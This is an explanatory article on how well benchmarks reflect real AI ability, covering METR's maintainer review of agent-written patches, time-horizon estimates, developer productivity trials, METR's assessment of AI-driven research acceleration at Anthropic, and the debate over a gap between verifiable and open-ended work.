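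METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. To allow for this strictness or inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

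The maintainers' reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more patches that did not fix the reported fault. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many tasks that had previously failed them, but with badly written code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models. Other patches fixed the fault but broke something else in the project.

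These rejections are best read as showing what a project would get if it accepted an agent's first draft because the tests passed, not as a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after a maintainer's comments, and METR expects better instructions to solve many of the style problems. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

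METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. By these figures, the automatic tests seriously overstate what agents can do today. But if both horizons doubled every 131 days, as METR's main measure has since 2023, the maintainers' horizon would reach 50 minutes only about a year after the automatic one did.

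The data can't show whether both horizons grow equally fast. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that were state of the art at release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in one of the three projects the gap shrank. Percentage points are also a poor way to compare growth when one score starts much lower than the other, as with the Remote Labor Index.

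### Messy work and missing context

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. In their 2025 study of time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 properties each had. For example, a task scored a point if the agent could make a mistake it couldn't undo, if it had to use a limited resource carefully, or if the situation changed while it worked. The average task scored about 3, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

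Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length predicted, but success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. This is evidence against the idea that progress stops when work becomes slightly messier. The evidence doesn't extend to research, because the suite had no tasks that messy.

METR's tasks are self-contained, which suited the people it timed because they were new to the projects. An experienced employee's work relies on things nobody wrote down, such as why the code contains an odd-looking line or which solution the team tried last year and abandoned. An agent without access to that history starts as a newcomer every time.

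Kwa and colleagues found that, on a handful of real jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held in general, an agent with a 12-hour horizon measured against newcomers would have a horizon of 40 minutes to 2.4 hours measured against experienced staff. Horizons measured against staff would also grow more slowly if familiarity helps more on longer tasks.

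Transformer criticizes the human times for a different reason, saying that METR took them from a small, biased sample of its own peers. If those peers are unusually quick, METR's horizons are too low.

### Does AI save programmers time?

METR's staff estimated that the 15 patches they read would take 42 minutes each to fix, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The original programmers took 78 minutes on average to do the tasks themselves. Even an unusable patch should therefore save time, unless writing the instructions, waiting for the agent and reading its code take up the time saved.

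A randomised trial can measure all of this together. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR later suggested that this slowdown was slightly less surprising given the gap between code that passes tests and code that maintainers would accept. The results apply to the tools of early 2025, before most developers worked with agents that could carry out a whole task.

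METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers needed 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than estimated, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

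Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will record a saving of only 14%.

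METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people further. Time was also hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

Developers' reluctance to give up AI shows that they value it, but it is weaker evidence that AI saves them time. In the first trial, METR found developers' own estimates of the effect quite unreliable. METR has nevertheless turned partly to surveys. In a post that May about a survey of AI use, METR (2026) called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. Trials are more carefully controlled, but they are expensive, and it is hard to work out from their results what METR most wants to know, such as how much AI speeds up AI research.

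### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published its first detailed estimate of that quantity for one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it.

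The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. One reason for the 1.4 figure being lower may be that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look steeper. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR's team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

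Outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not publish estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, important intermediate measurements, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The report also omits METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so readers can treat the 80% only as an informed opinion.

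If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation, so

rate of progress = rate from algorithms + rate from computation.

If algorithms supplied half of the old rate of progress and only they sped up, their contribution would have to triple for the total to double (3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this increase. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each, making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computation requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because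 each further improvement is harder to find.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The match with Cotra's figure is weak support for either number, because staff voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the answers as very loose evidence, and Cotra's result depends heavily on assumptions about labour and computation. But the argument explains how people could become ten times faster at their own work while the company's progress only doubled.

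The assessment is better evidence of usable work than another benchmark score, because the agents were helping with real research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI. Programming an experiment is a fairly well-specified task once someone has decided what to test. METR also found that, without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

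The doubled rate measures progress only on well-specified tasks. A developer that gets better at training models on checkable problems could double its progress on benchmarks while its models' judgement improves no faster than before, and the gap in performance between well-specified tasks and tasks that need judgement would then grow faster too. It is equally possible that better pretraining has sped up progress on both. METR regards the link between these benchmarks and broader real-world ability as uncertain, and nobody has published a comparable rate for open-ended work.

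### How tests can understate ability

Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. A professional who spends a week on a task costs an employer thousands of dollars, while a tester may stop an agent after a few dollars' worth of tokens. Results also depend on the harness. METR used a basic one when it compared automatic and human grading, and thought a better harness or a few good examples might close part of the gap.

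OpenAI has found that some coding benchmarks have faulty tasks, whose tests check for one particular change and can reject other valid solutions. A test might require an exact error message that isn't in the instructions. If such faults make 8% of a benchmark's tasks impossible, a model that scores 90% has failed only about 2% of the remaining tasks.

In METR's maintainer study, the tests rejected few usable patches. Maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. METR did not choose those patches at random, and SWE-bench Verified had already been checked for unfair tests. Still, for the models in that study, many more unusable patches passed the tests than usable patches failed them.

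*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* argues that benchmarks overstate ability because developers can easily optimise for precisely specified, automatically graded tasks, but also understate it because they allow agents little time and money. The paper recommends giving agents a few long, messy tasks in the real world and studying closely what happens. It also introduces CRUX, a project by 17 researchers to run such evaluations regularly.

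For the first one, the researchers asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent succeeded, and a person had to step in only once, for something the agent could have avoided. A benchmark would have scored this as zero if it counted any help as failure, or as a complete success if it counted only the published app. The detailed account is more useful than either score because it shows how little help the agent needed.

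A single success cannot show how reliable an agent is, because an agent that fails 95% of the time can still succeed on its one attempt. Evaluations like this can give early warning that something has become possible, but it takes many more runs to find out whether a business could depend on it. These evaluations also leave more to the researchers' judgement in choosing the task and deciding which kinds of help count.

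### Is there a growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan claim that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and what it can do on open-ended ones. Part of the apparent gap might instead come from poor measurement, or from organisations being slow to use abilities AI already has. Evidence for one of these explanations is often used to support another.

There is good evidence that models have been worse at open-ended work. The maintainer review is the most direct, because the patches stayed the same and only the standard changed. METR's November update supports this for newer models. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at one of the update's tasks, which was to score philosophical arguments. OpenAI also said that its models did less well on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite. But those tasks were both harder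 and less verifiable, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. The maintainer study's results suggested that it is but could not establish it, and Kwa and colleagues found similar progress on messier and cleaner tasks. METR's ratings of evaluations designed by models also rose over a year, which is substantial progress on work that calls for judgement. That progress may still be slower than progress in programming, but the two can't be compared directly because they have no common scale.

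Poor measurement could hide a growing gap as easily as it could create the appearance of one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already adopted, and judges of philosophical arguments or research plans are unlikely to be more consistent. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update with Kinniment and others, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said that much more work was necessary. It is fair to call the gap a "chasm" in some kinds of work, but present evidence does not establish that it is growing.

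Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. The developer trials provide little support for this in programming, where people adopted AI quickly, perhaps faster than its measured benefits justified. In the first trial, developers were slower when they were allowed to use AI. By the second, many refused to work without it, although METR had not yet been able to show that it saved them time. According to METR's February update, Claude Code alone wrote about 4% of public code changes on GitHub.

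Anthropic's experience fits their view better. Its staff had strong reasons to use AI and felt they worked 12 times faster, yet the company's progress only doubled, in part because experiments still needed computation. A hospital or a tax office has many more steps that an agent cannot speed up, such as approvals, inspections and other people's decisions, so slow effects there would not be evidence that models lack ability. A better test of slow adoption would be to find work that an organisation's own experts already accept from an agent, and measure how long the organisation takes to hand it over.
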